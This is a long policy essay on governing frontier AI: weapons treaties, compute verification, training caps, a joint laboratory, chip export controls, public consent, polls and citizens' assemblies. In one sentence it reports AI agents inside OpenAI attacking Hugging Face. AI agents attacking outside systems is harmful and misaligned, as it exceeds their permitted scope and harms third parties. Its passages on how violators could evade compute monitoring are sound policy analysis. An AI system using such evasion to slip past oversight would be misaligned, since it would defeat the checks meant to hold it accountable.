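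At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. On 21 November, delegates reached a compromise that gives government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

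The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and restrict the rest. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the committee cites an October UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. Those states could leave the current forum, which decides by consensus, and write their own treaty, as other states did for landmines in 1997. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did. If they also stayed out of an autonomous weapons treaty, it would not bind the countries most able to build the weapons.

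The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have an understanding about human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* quotes Bessent as saying that the two leaders agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement mentions this. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is easier to keep, because neither army has much reason to let software launch a nuclear missile.

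Outsiders could not easily check the broader promise, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. The person's role can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. These weapons are also harder to give up than blinding lasers were, because armies already use some of them in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

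### An inspectorate

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA's inspectors check the nuclear material that states declare, so they would notice if enough for a bomb went missing. An AI version would cover projects above a set level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict deployment.

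Chesterman and Hall keep the name but few of the powers in their proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments train regulators, but it would not license every model. They want willing countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea to begin without the United States and China, so that neither can hold up the process. They criticise Altman for leaving the UN out of the US-led forum he proposed in July 2026.

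A coalition without the United States and China would have few frontier developers to inspect, but it could have considerable influence over the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory those chips need. If countries like these required their companies to report every sale, they would know a good deal about who could train a frontier model. The United States would probably resist, since it uses the same companies to enforce its own export controls.

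The IAEA's record also shows that inspectors can warn of a weapons programme without having the power to stop it. In 1992 they found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors' finding. A warning about an AI capability might come only months before the capability does, so governments would need to agree beforehand on how to respond.

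### What inspectors could count

Verification, or checking that a party keeps its side of an agreement, is easiest for physical things. Chips, data centres and electricity can all be counted or measured, and a large training run needs a lot of each. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose it achieves 40% of that in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A 30-day run would then need roughly the following:

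| Size of run (operations) | Where the figure matters | Chips | Power | Homes using as much electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | California's threshold | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Over 100,000 |
| 10^25 | The EU's threshold | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Over 10,000 |
| 10^24 | The cap in one draft treaty | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Over 1,000 |

Satellites can see a building that draws 140 megawatts, including its cooling equipment and power lines, but a 1.4-megawatt cluster could fit in a few rooms of an ordinary data centre. A violator could also spread a run over ten months and use a tenth of the chips. Newer chips also need less power for the same work.

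Inspectors who have a list of a state's chips can check a random sample of them. If the state secretly uses 5% of its listed chips for a forbidden run, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95^60), whether the list holds ten thousand chips or a million. But random checks can't find chips that are missing from the list. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that Chinese companies could be renting a quarter of their total AI computing power in other countries by the end of 2026, and a third by the end of 2027. Inspectors who counted only the chips in China would miss this rented computing power.

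Finding a chip also doesn't show what it is being used for. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer later hands over the training data and steps, and an inspector reruns a random sample of the steps to see whether the fingerprints match. The rerun would expose trade secrets unless it took place on machines that both sides trusted. No governments are known to use the method on each other.

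Reinforcement learning is harder to detect, because much of the work consists of running a model repeatedly, which looks a lot like serving customers. Better algorithms are even harder to detect. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in under four and a half years, and the hardware would fit in a few rooms instead of a data centre that a satellite could spot. Plutonium is much easier to police, because the amount needed for a bomb is not expected to fall nearly as fast.

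Current methods could probably verify a state's promise not to build enormous new data centres, and perhaps a promise not to start enormous training runs in known data centres. They could not verify a promise to stop looking for better algorithms or to keep a finished model out of military use.

### A treaty that caps training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian non-profit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted the most detailed cap on the size of training runs. Its November 2025 proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also require anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips to keep them in a monitored facility.

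With a limit as low as 16 chips, secretly breaking the cap would take too long to be useful. On the assumptions in the table, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but nearly five years to reach 10^24. Someone who stayed just under the limit could still train small models unseen. A limit this low would also require inspectors to supervise many universities and ordinary businesses, and the limits would have to fall as algorithms improved. The draft would therefore restrict research into algorithms too, as Yudkowsky and Soares' book proposes.

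A cap on operations is also only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what people fear. In his review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman reports that Maas is skeptical of bans on AI techniques, because the same technique often has harmless uses, and prefers to focus on capabilities. Capabilities are a better target in principle, but nobody can test them until a model has been trained. A treaty could combine the two, using computing power to decide which projects inspectors examine and capabilities to decide which of those projects must stop.

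Neither leading government has shown any interest. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chesterman thinks that major changes in global institutions usually need a crisis, as when the First World War produced the League of Nations and Hiroshima led to the IAEA. He says swift action is sometimes possible, citing the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. But manufacturers could replace the chemicals that harmed the ozone layer, while companies that sell frontier AI have no substitute for it. If governments will negotiate only after a crisis, the best use of a draft treaty may be to have it ready when one happens.

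### One laboratory for everyone

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954 because its 12 founding members could not afford the equipment separately. The phrase "CERN for AI" covers at least two proposals. One is a public laboratory that would work on safety and useful applications alongside private companies. It would do good research but would not slow an AI race, and might add another competitor.

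Others want only one laboratory in the world to be allowed to build the most powerful systems. The investor Ian Hogarth described such a laboratory in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 and compared it to an island. Later that year Andrea Miotti and two colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, with a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. This plan therefore needs the same verification as a cap, plus an agreement about who runs the laboratory.

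CERN is a poor model for a joint laboratory to build superintelligence. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so no member can fall behind by joining. If a superintelligence laboratory published its models, every government and criminal in the world could use them. Such a laboratory would also cost far more than CERN. The $30 billion that SoftBank promised to OpenAI would pay for CERN for more than 15 years.

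Whether one project would reduce racing depends on who belongs to it. A project that included both the United States and China, and that could verify the ban elsewhere, would remove most of the reason to race. A project of only democratic countries would end the race among their companies but might alarm China. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, disaster is less likely with fewer teams and more likely with greater hostility between them, so the hostility such a project caused could offset the benefit of having fewer teams.

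One project would also concentrate power, because whoever controlled the only model would have no rival. If several companies have models of similar strength, a government that misuses one of them may be hindered by the others. A single theft of the project's model could also pass the whole capability to someone else. The member states could share control through votes, and researchers at Forethought have suggested Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a precedent. The American member began with about 61% of the consortium, but the permanent agreement of 1973 limited any member to 40% of the votes.

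States' votes matter less if all the machines are in one country, because the host could seize them by force. Engineers could require several states to approve each use of the model, or divide the hardware among them, but nobody knows whether these safeguards would stop a determined host. Of the six designs, a global project would be the safest if it worked but would do the most harm if it failed. A Western project would carry much of the same risk without ending the race. Several projects under common inspection seem a better starting point, because governments could merge them later, whereas a single project would be very hard to break up.

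### Chips as a condition or an obstacle

Every proposed agreement that relies on verification runs into the dispute over chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Bessent said in November that the best chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department added restrictions. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements.

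Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". People who share his view think controls make cooperation possible, because a country with a secure lead can slow down without falling behind. Some evidence supports this. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks. But the same confidence can make a leader less willing to cooperate. When reporters asked Trump in September about working with China on AI, he said he did not want to, because the United States was so far ahead.

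The opposite view is that China will not accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back. The events of November count against the strongest version of this claim, since Xi met Trump three days after the new rule and, by Bessent's account, reached the understanding on military decisions. A weaker version is still plausible, because a spoken understanding is a much smaller concession than a treaty. Nothing so far shows that Beijing would open its data centres to inspectors while Washington restricts what goes into them.

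Controls can also both help and hinder verification. The new duty to identify end users gives American officials some of the information an inspectorate would need, but controls give buyers a reason to hide chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. Controls also encourage China to build its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few H200s for that reason, and he thinks they are many years behind. If they catch up, nobody outside China will be able to count Chinese chips by watching foreign suppliers.

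One possible bargain would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in return have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The United States could sell better chips to Chinese companies that let inspectors monitor how they use them. American officials would worry that China might learn to evade the monitoring once it had the chips, and Chinese officials would object that American data centres were not being inspected. The second objection would be easier to meet, because the American government could open its own companies' data centres to the same inspectors.

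## Should the public decide before deployment, and how could it?

Governments would negotiate all of these agreements, and companies would still decide which models to build and release. Ordinary people have no formal role in either decision. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials make high-stakes choices in backroom meetings, without political accountability. Sam Altman, whom Austin quotes, may be right that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency, but he was not elected to make that decision.

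Behind the complaint is an argument with three premises.

1. Deploying frontier AI imposes serious risks on people who did not agree to them.
2. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people needs their consent, or at least a fair public decision.
3. Consent that comes after an irreversible step comes too late.

If all three are true, the public should decide before deployment.

The companies' own staff provide the best support for the claim about risk. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who works on safety there, says more senior employees tend to be more worried. They may be wrong, and METR's best guess was that mid-2026 models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But a company whose researchers publish such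 estimates can't easily reply that the risk is trivial.

### Cars, aircraft and consent

People accept many risks that others impose on them. Road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or one in 8,500, including pedestrians who were never asked to accept the risk. A 10% chance of extinction from AI over ten years is roughly 1% a year, about 90 times the yearly risk of dying on an American road. But someone who puts the chance of extinction this decade below one in 850 can say that AI exposes the average person to less danger than traffic does.

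The risks from cars and AI differ in more than size. Legislators decided how to limit the risk from cars by setting speed limits and requiring licences and insurance, and voters can replace those legislators. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Even people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. AI might pass this test in a country that shares the gains, but someone in a country with no AI industry could bear the same risk of extinction while gaining much less.

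Aircraft are an even worse example for the objection, because a regulator has to certify an airliner before it carries passengers, but no one consults each household under the flight path. If everyone's consent were necessary, each of eight billion people would have a veto and nobody could build anything. So the consent premise is plausible only in its weaker form, which requires a fair public decision, and an accountable agency can sometimes make that decision without a referendum.

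### The victims of delay

Not building AI also harms people. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* asks what to tell a man with advanced cancer whose treatment an international committee has held back. Bostrom's calculation showed that the harm from delay could be very large, so a public decision shouldn't assume that stopping is harmless.

That argument is about what the public should decide, and it doesn't show that companies should decide instead. People with cancer can vote too, and the companies profit from one of the answers. There is still a real danger of bias, because most of the people whom a future medicine would save don't yet know they will need it, so they won't turn up to speak. Organisers of a public debate could partly correct for this by calling doctors and patients' groups as witnesses.

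### Knowledge and time

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the public can judge such questions. In *The Urge To Regulate*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that collective discussion has to pander to people who don't understand much about a very complicated world, and that it rewards those who find new things to control. He would usually wait for substantial, concrete problems, and suggests that decision markets, in which people bet on the results of a policy, might do better than talk. Such markets could help with questions about jobs or energy prices, but not with the risk of extinction, because nobody who bet on it could collect.

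*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post from August 2026, addresses the worry that the public lacks expertise by dividing up the work. A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to mirror the population, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. The post recommends assemblies for deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and for reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Under its proposal, specialists would diagnose technical incidents, and officials would respond to emergencies within limits an assembly had set beforehand.

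This works well when specialists agree about the facts, but on AI they don't. An assembly that heard Geoffrey Irving put the risk at 50% and another expert put it below 1% would have to decide whom to believe, as well as which values to apply. But a minister or a chief executive has the same problem, and the chief executive has a financial stake in the answer.

Deliberation is also slow. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, with 150 members, worked from October 2019 to June 2020. If Anthropic kept training a model about every six weeks, as it did in mid-2026, it would train about six during an assembly of that length. Such an assembly therefore couldn't usefully judge a particular model, but it could set conditions for all of them, such as the level of risk at which a company has to stop.

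### Whose voters?

Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and the other 96% would share the danger if they voted to go ahead. A Chinese developer might carry on even if Americans voted to stop. People in other countries may also see AI differently. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

Dossier makes the opposite complaint, that an international body would override American voters. Both complaints have some force, but they apply to different questions. A national vote is a good way to settle what happens inside a country, such as where companies build data centres or whether hospitals may let AI prescribe drugs. It is a poor way to settle whether to risk everyone's life, and no voting body exists for that kind of question.

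### Which steps are irreversible

A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, so most releases are reversible for a while. The argument from consent therefore doesn't justify a public vote before each release. It is much stronger for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, letting AI build its successors without supervision, or making an army dependent on AI, because these are harder to reverse.

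Some irreversible changes have no single moment of decision. If companies gradually replace their junior staff over ten years, nobody will announce when the old arrangement became impossible to restore. A vote before deployment would not help in such cases, and regular reviews would suit the problem better.

### Why release may be too late

People who want a public decision before deployment usually mean before public release, but some of the danger comes earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. A public debate about Anthropic's June 2026 release of its strongest class of models would have started when the models had already existed for four months.

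The gap matters more when AI helps to build its successors. A debate in October about whether to release the model that Anthropic finished in July would have been about a model the company had already replaced twice, and which may have helped to build its replacements.

The public also sees little evidence about internal use, which limits what people can debate. A workable public decision would probably have to come before the model exists and apply to a type of use. For example, voters or an assembly could decide that no company may let AI run its own research without human review, and leave regulators to find out which companies are doing so.

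### What polls show

American polls consistently show that most people want more caution. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on the pace of AI development. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos on whether AI is good or bad. The table also includes two polls from 2025, one by Gallup and one for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

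| Poll | When and who | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April–May 2025, 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go quickly |
| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025, 2,000 US adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proved safe and controllable, or never; 5% as fast as possible |
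| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 US adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | October 2026, US adults | Is AI good or bad for society, and for you personally? | Society: 57% bad, 42% good. Personally: 49% bad, 50% good |

Sampling error can't explain majorities of this size, since AP-NORC's margin is plus or minus 2.9 points. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

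The polls are less informative about what people would choose if they had to give something up. AP-NORC asked how important several goals should be to the government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many gave that rating to protecting workers. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents didn't have to rank the goals, so they could rate all of them very important.

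CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a mid-September poll of 2,051 adults, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and also wanted their country to develop AI faster than China. These wishes can conflict, so a president could cite the poll in support of either a treaty or a race.

The wording of a poll can also affect its results. Austin reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. If one question covered both, some respondents may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Polls are clearer about what people fear than about whom they want in charge. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, writes that nearly eight in ten Americans think government regulation is urgent but that they agree little about how to do it or whom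 to trust. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

Polls also can't show how much people care. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin ranks AI fourth or fifth among the issues that drove voters against the governing party in November 2026. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump takes 290 and 67 votes, so even a united Democratic party would need up to 40 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to pass an AI law he rejected.

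Americans can also comment on draft federal rules, and agencies have to consider what they receive, but this gives ordinary people little influence. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on AI and excluded 10,452 as too short to contain much of substance. Individuals had written about 80% of the excluded comments. The researchers also left out mass campaigns, because earlier research found that these hardly affect the final rules.

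### Two British trials

Britain has twice held a large public debate about a technology before the government decided whether to allow it. The first, *GM Nation?*, was about genetically modified (GM) crops. The government set up an independent board to run it, and most of the debate took place over six weeks in June and July 2003. Anyone could attend one of roughly 675 meetings, and people returned about 37,000 questionnaires. The board also recruited 77 people with no history of campaigning, who met twice in small groups, with two weeks in between to read about the subject.

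Of the people who returned questionnaires, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. These respondents had chosen to take part, and many felt strongly. A separate survey of 1,363 people found 36% against GM food, 13% in favour and about 40% on neither side. The 77 people who were recruited started out more open to the benefits than the questionnaire respondents, but became more worried as they learned more.

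In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and refused GM beet and oilseed rape. It relied mainly on field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife, whose results came out three months after the debate ended. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because the company thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic to grow. No farmer has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since. The debate probably made ministers more cautious, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the trials or of supermarkets that had already stopped selling GM food.

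The second debate went better. Faults in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, can cause severe inherited disease. Doctors can prevent parents from passing them on by moving the parents' genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, but British law then forbade using this method on patients. In January 2012 ministers asked the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, to find out what the public thought.

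The regulator held workshops in three cities, surveyed nearly 1,000 people chosen to represent the population, ran open meetings, spoke to patients and invited anyone to fill in a questionnaire. In March 2013 it told ministers that it had found general support for allowing the treatment under strict control. A panel of scientists separately reviewed the safety evidence. In February 2015, MPs approved the rules by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Ten years later, doctors in Newcastle reported the birth of eight babies after the treatment.

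When the government asked for comments on its draft rules in 2014, 1,152 of the 1,857 responses opposed them. Ministers went ahead because they trusted the representative survey and the workshops more than the responses of people who chose to write in. That was statistically sensible, but an official who runs several kinds of consultation can rely on whichever gives the most convenient result. The remedy is to announce beforehand which kind will count.

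Several differences help explain why the mitochondrial debate settled more than the GM one. The mitochondrial question was narrow, and evidence on safety was available during the debate. Few families would use the treatment, and other people would not be exposed to it as they could be to GM crops, through food or nearby fields. AI is more like GM crops in all these respects.

In both cases, though, the company or the doctors could not go ahead until the government approved, so the debate informed a decision that ministers already had to make. AI developers in the United States and Europe need no such permission before they train or release a model. A British-style debate about a frontier model could therefore reach a clear conclusion without any pending government decision to inform.

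In the summer of 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. *When the Future Came to City Hall* (Observer, 2026) describes how the city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research, with safeguards much like those that scientists at Asilomar had recommended. The article credits these clear rules with drawing biotechnology companies to the city. Harvard and MIT probably drew more of them, but the rules didn't drive the industry away. The board's decision counted because Harvard needed the city's consent and could not easily move.

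### What companies have asked

AI companies have consulted the public several times, mostly about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a test model on the public's principles, and Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it was less biased in some areas than a model trained on Anthropic's.

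The participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, so the exercise couldn't show whether argument would have changed their minds. It had only a small effect on Anthropic, which later added one principle from it, on respect for people with disabilities, to Claude's rules. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team had written with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself.

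Meta went further towards real deliberation. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants. Stanford surveyed participants before and after the first of these and found that they became somewhat more positive about AI, the opposite of what happened to the 77 recruits in *GM Nation?*. Deliberation evidently changes opinions, but neither enthusiasts nor critics can count on it to change them in their favour.

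In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never grew into anything that matched the company's reach. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and changed some of its written rules where respondents disagreed with them. That year Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, but the sample included only people who had already chosen to use the product.

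Public deliberation had a bigger result when a government with the power to legislate organized it. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. About 450 people then discussed online what to do about scam advertisements that used AI to fake celebrities. They wanted platforms to be responsible for such advertisements, and the legislature passed a law requiring this in July. That question was easier than how fast frontier AI should advance, since hardly anybody defends scams.

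*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving an American panel some of that power through government purchasing. A council of 100 citizens chosen by lot would train for three months and then serve for two years. It would pick three model constitutions from drafts by companies, researchers and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Developers could ignore the council's choices but would lose federal contracts. This has a realistic chance of changing what companies do, although a company that could afford to lose the contracts could ignore the council, and a government that wanted to buy only from that company could get around the rule.

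### An assembly for the whole world

In September 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already suggested governing AI through people chosen by lot. In the newer proposal, Landemore and Tang tie the idea to the race between companies and states, which they see as a stag hunt, meaning that each side mainly needs assurance that the others are holding back.

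They say assurance requires verification and a witness every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could do the checking. But the companies choose these evaluators and define the danger levels they test for, so a rival government has little reason to trust their findings. An assembly that represented humanity and was independent of companies and governments would be more credible.

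Landemore's plan from August deals with the shortage of time by working in three stages:

1. Within months, AI models on the largest platforms would question a large share of the world's population and draft a short statement of what people want AI to do and never do. It would report differences between regions instead of averaging them away.
2. People would then discuss and amend the draft in live online groups, with AI as the facilitator.
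3. National and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a concluding global assembly, which the United Nations would ideally convene. It could approve, change or replace the earlier texts.

If time ran out, the first stage would at least have produced something. She accepts that the users of AI platforms don't represent humanity and that nobody could easily trace how a model turned their answers into a text. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But those generations could do so through courts and elections, and a text drafted by companies' models would come with neither. The Carnegie Endowment for International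 Peace warned in May 2026 that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation.

Choosing the members would be harder than drafting a text. If seats were proportional to population, an assembly of 100 would have about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans. The US government would be unlikely to accept a verdict on American companies from such a body, and the Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government. An assembly this small could also misrepresent world opinion by chance. If 60% of humanity held a view, fewer than 3% of random assemblies of 100 would lack a majority for it, but if 55% held it, about 18% would. The organisers should therefore treat a narrow vote as no result, or draw several assemblies and see whether they agree.

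Landemore does not expect the outcome to be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces directly but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. The comparison also shows a weakness, because the declaration gained its influence slowly and AI companies are moving quickly. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026) recounts that Washington and Beijing both rejected the September calls for pacing from the heads of the leading companies. They could dismiss 100 strangers even more easily.

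Governments do not always follow the recommendations of national citizens' assemblies. President Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and watered down others. In early 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because voters backed its recommendation in a 2018 referendum. *New Paper*, published by DemNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, reports that organisers have now run more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. It cites growing evidence that they reduce polarisation and build trust, though they are slow and expensive. That evidence mostly concerns participants, who are a tiny fraction of the people a decision affects.

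An assembly could also meet too soon. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* describes a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s that concluded air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Governments might have cited that verdict for years. Similarly, an assembly in 2026 might spend its time on deepfakes and jobs, and officials might then treat the public's view of superintelligence as settled. Fixing a date for a second assembly would reduce this risk, provided it had funding.

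Some of the structures for public deliberation already exist. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent global assembly whose first subject is climate, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies to feed into the UN's dialogue on AI. A smaller test would be more useful. A few middle-sized countries could hold assemblies on the same question with the same evidence, and promise beforehand to put the results to their parliaments. This would show how much people from different countries agree before anyone claimed to speak for humanity.

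### How AI should behave, or whether to build it

Garrison Lovely objects that the companies never ask the basic question in their consultations. In Obsolete he calls the consultations little more than dressed-up "market research", because the company asks only how people would adjust the technology and then decides whether to use the answers. *The societal disruption of artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece in the Dominion Post, compares this to asking people what they want for dinner, hearing "Thai", and offering them a choice of two pizzas.

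Lovely also says that no public would vote to build machines that replace its labour, but the polls don't support so strong a claim. They show that most Americans want slower AI development and want proof that superhuman AI is safe first, but the CBS poll found that they didn't want to stop development altogether. Nobody knows how they would vote on a specific question about superintelligence after a campaign in which doctors and investors argued for one side and the other side publicized Hubinger's estimate.

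The nearest thing to such a vote took place on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states to restrict construction, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Unlike the companies' consultations, these votes were on whether to build and could stop a project before it started.

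Opponents mostly campaigned on utility bills, water and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think about superintelligence. They are also easy to get around, because a company that loses in one town can build in another or abroad. If enough places refuse, computing power will become more expensive and frontier development may slow a little, but voters will not have decided how fast it should go. Residents near a data centre now have a say over its noise and water use, but no ballot has covered the much larger risks that Hubinger describes, which extend beyond the town.

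Amodei says he wants democratic processes to govern AI, and in a September interview with CBS he suggested some form of joint oversight by elected governments, which he called "the work of years". In February he had said he wouldn't yet give representative government a role in writing Claude's constitution, because legislation is so slow. Yet Lovely points out that Amodei has written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both of his estimates are right, elected governments will have a say only after the most important decision has been made.
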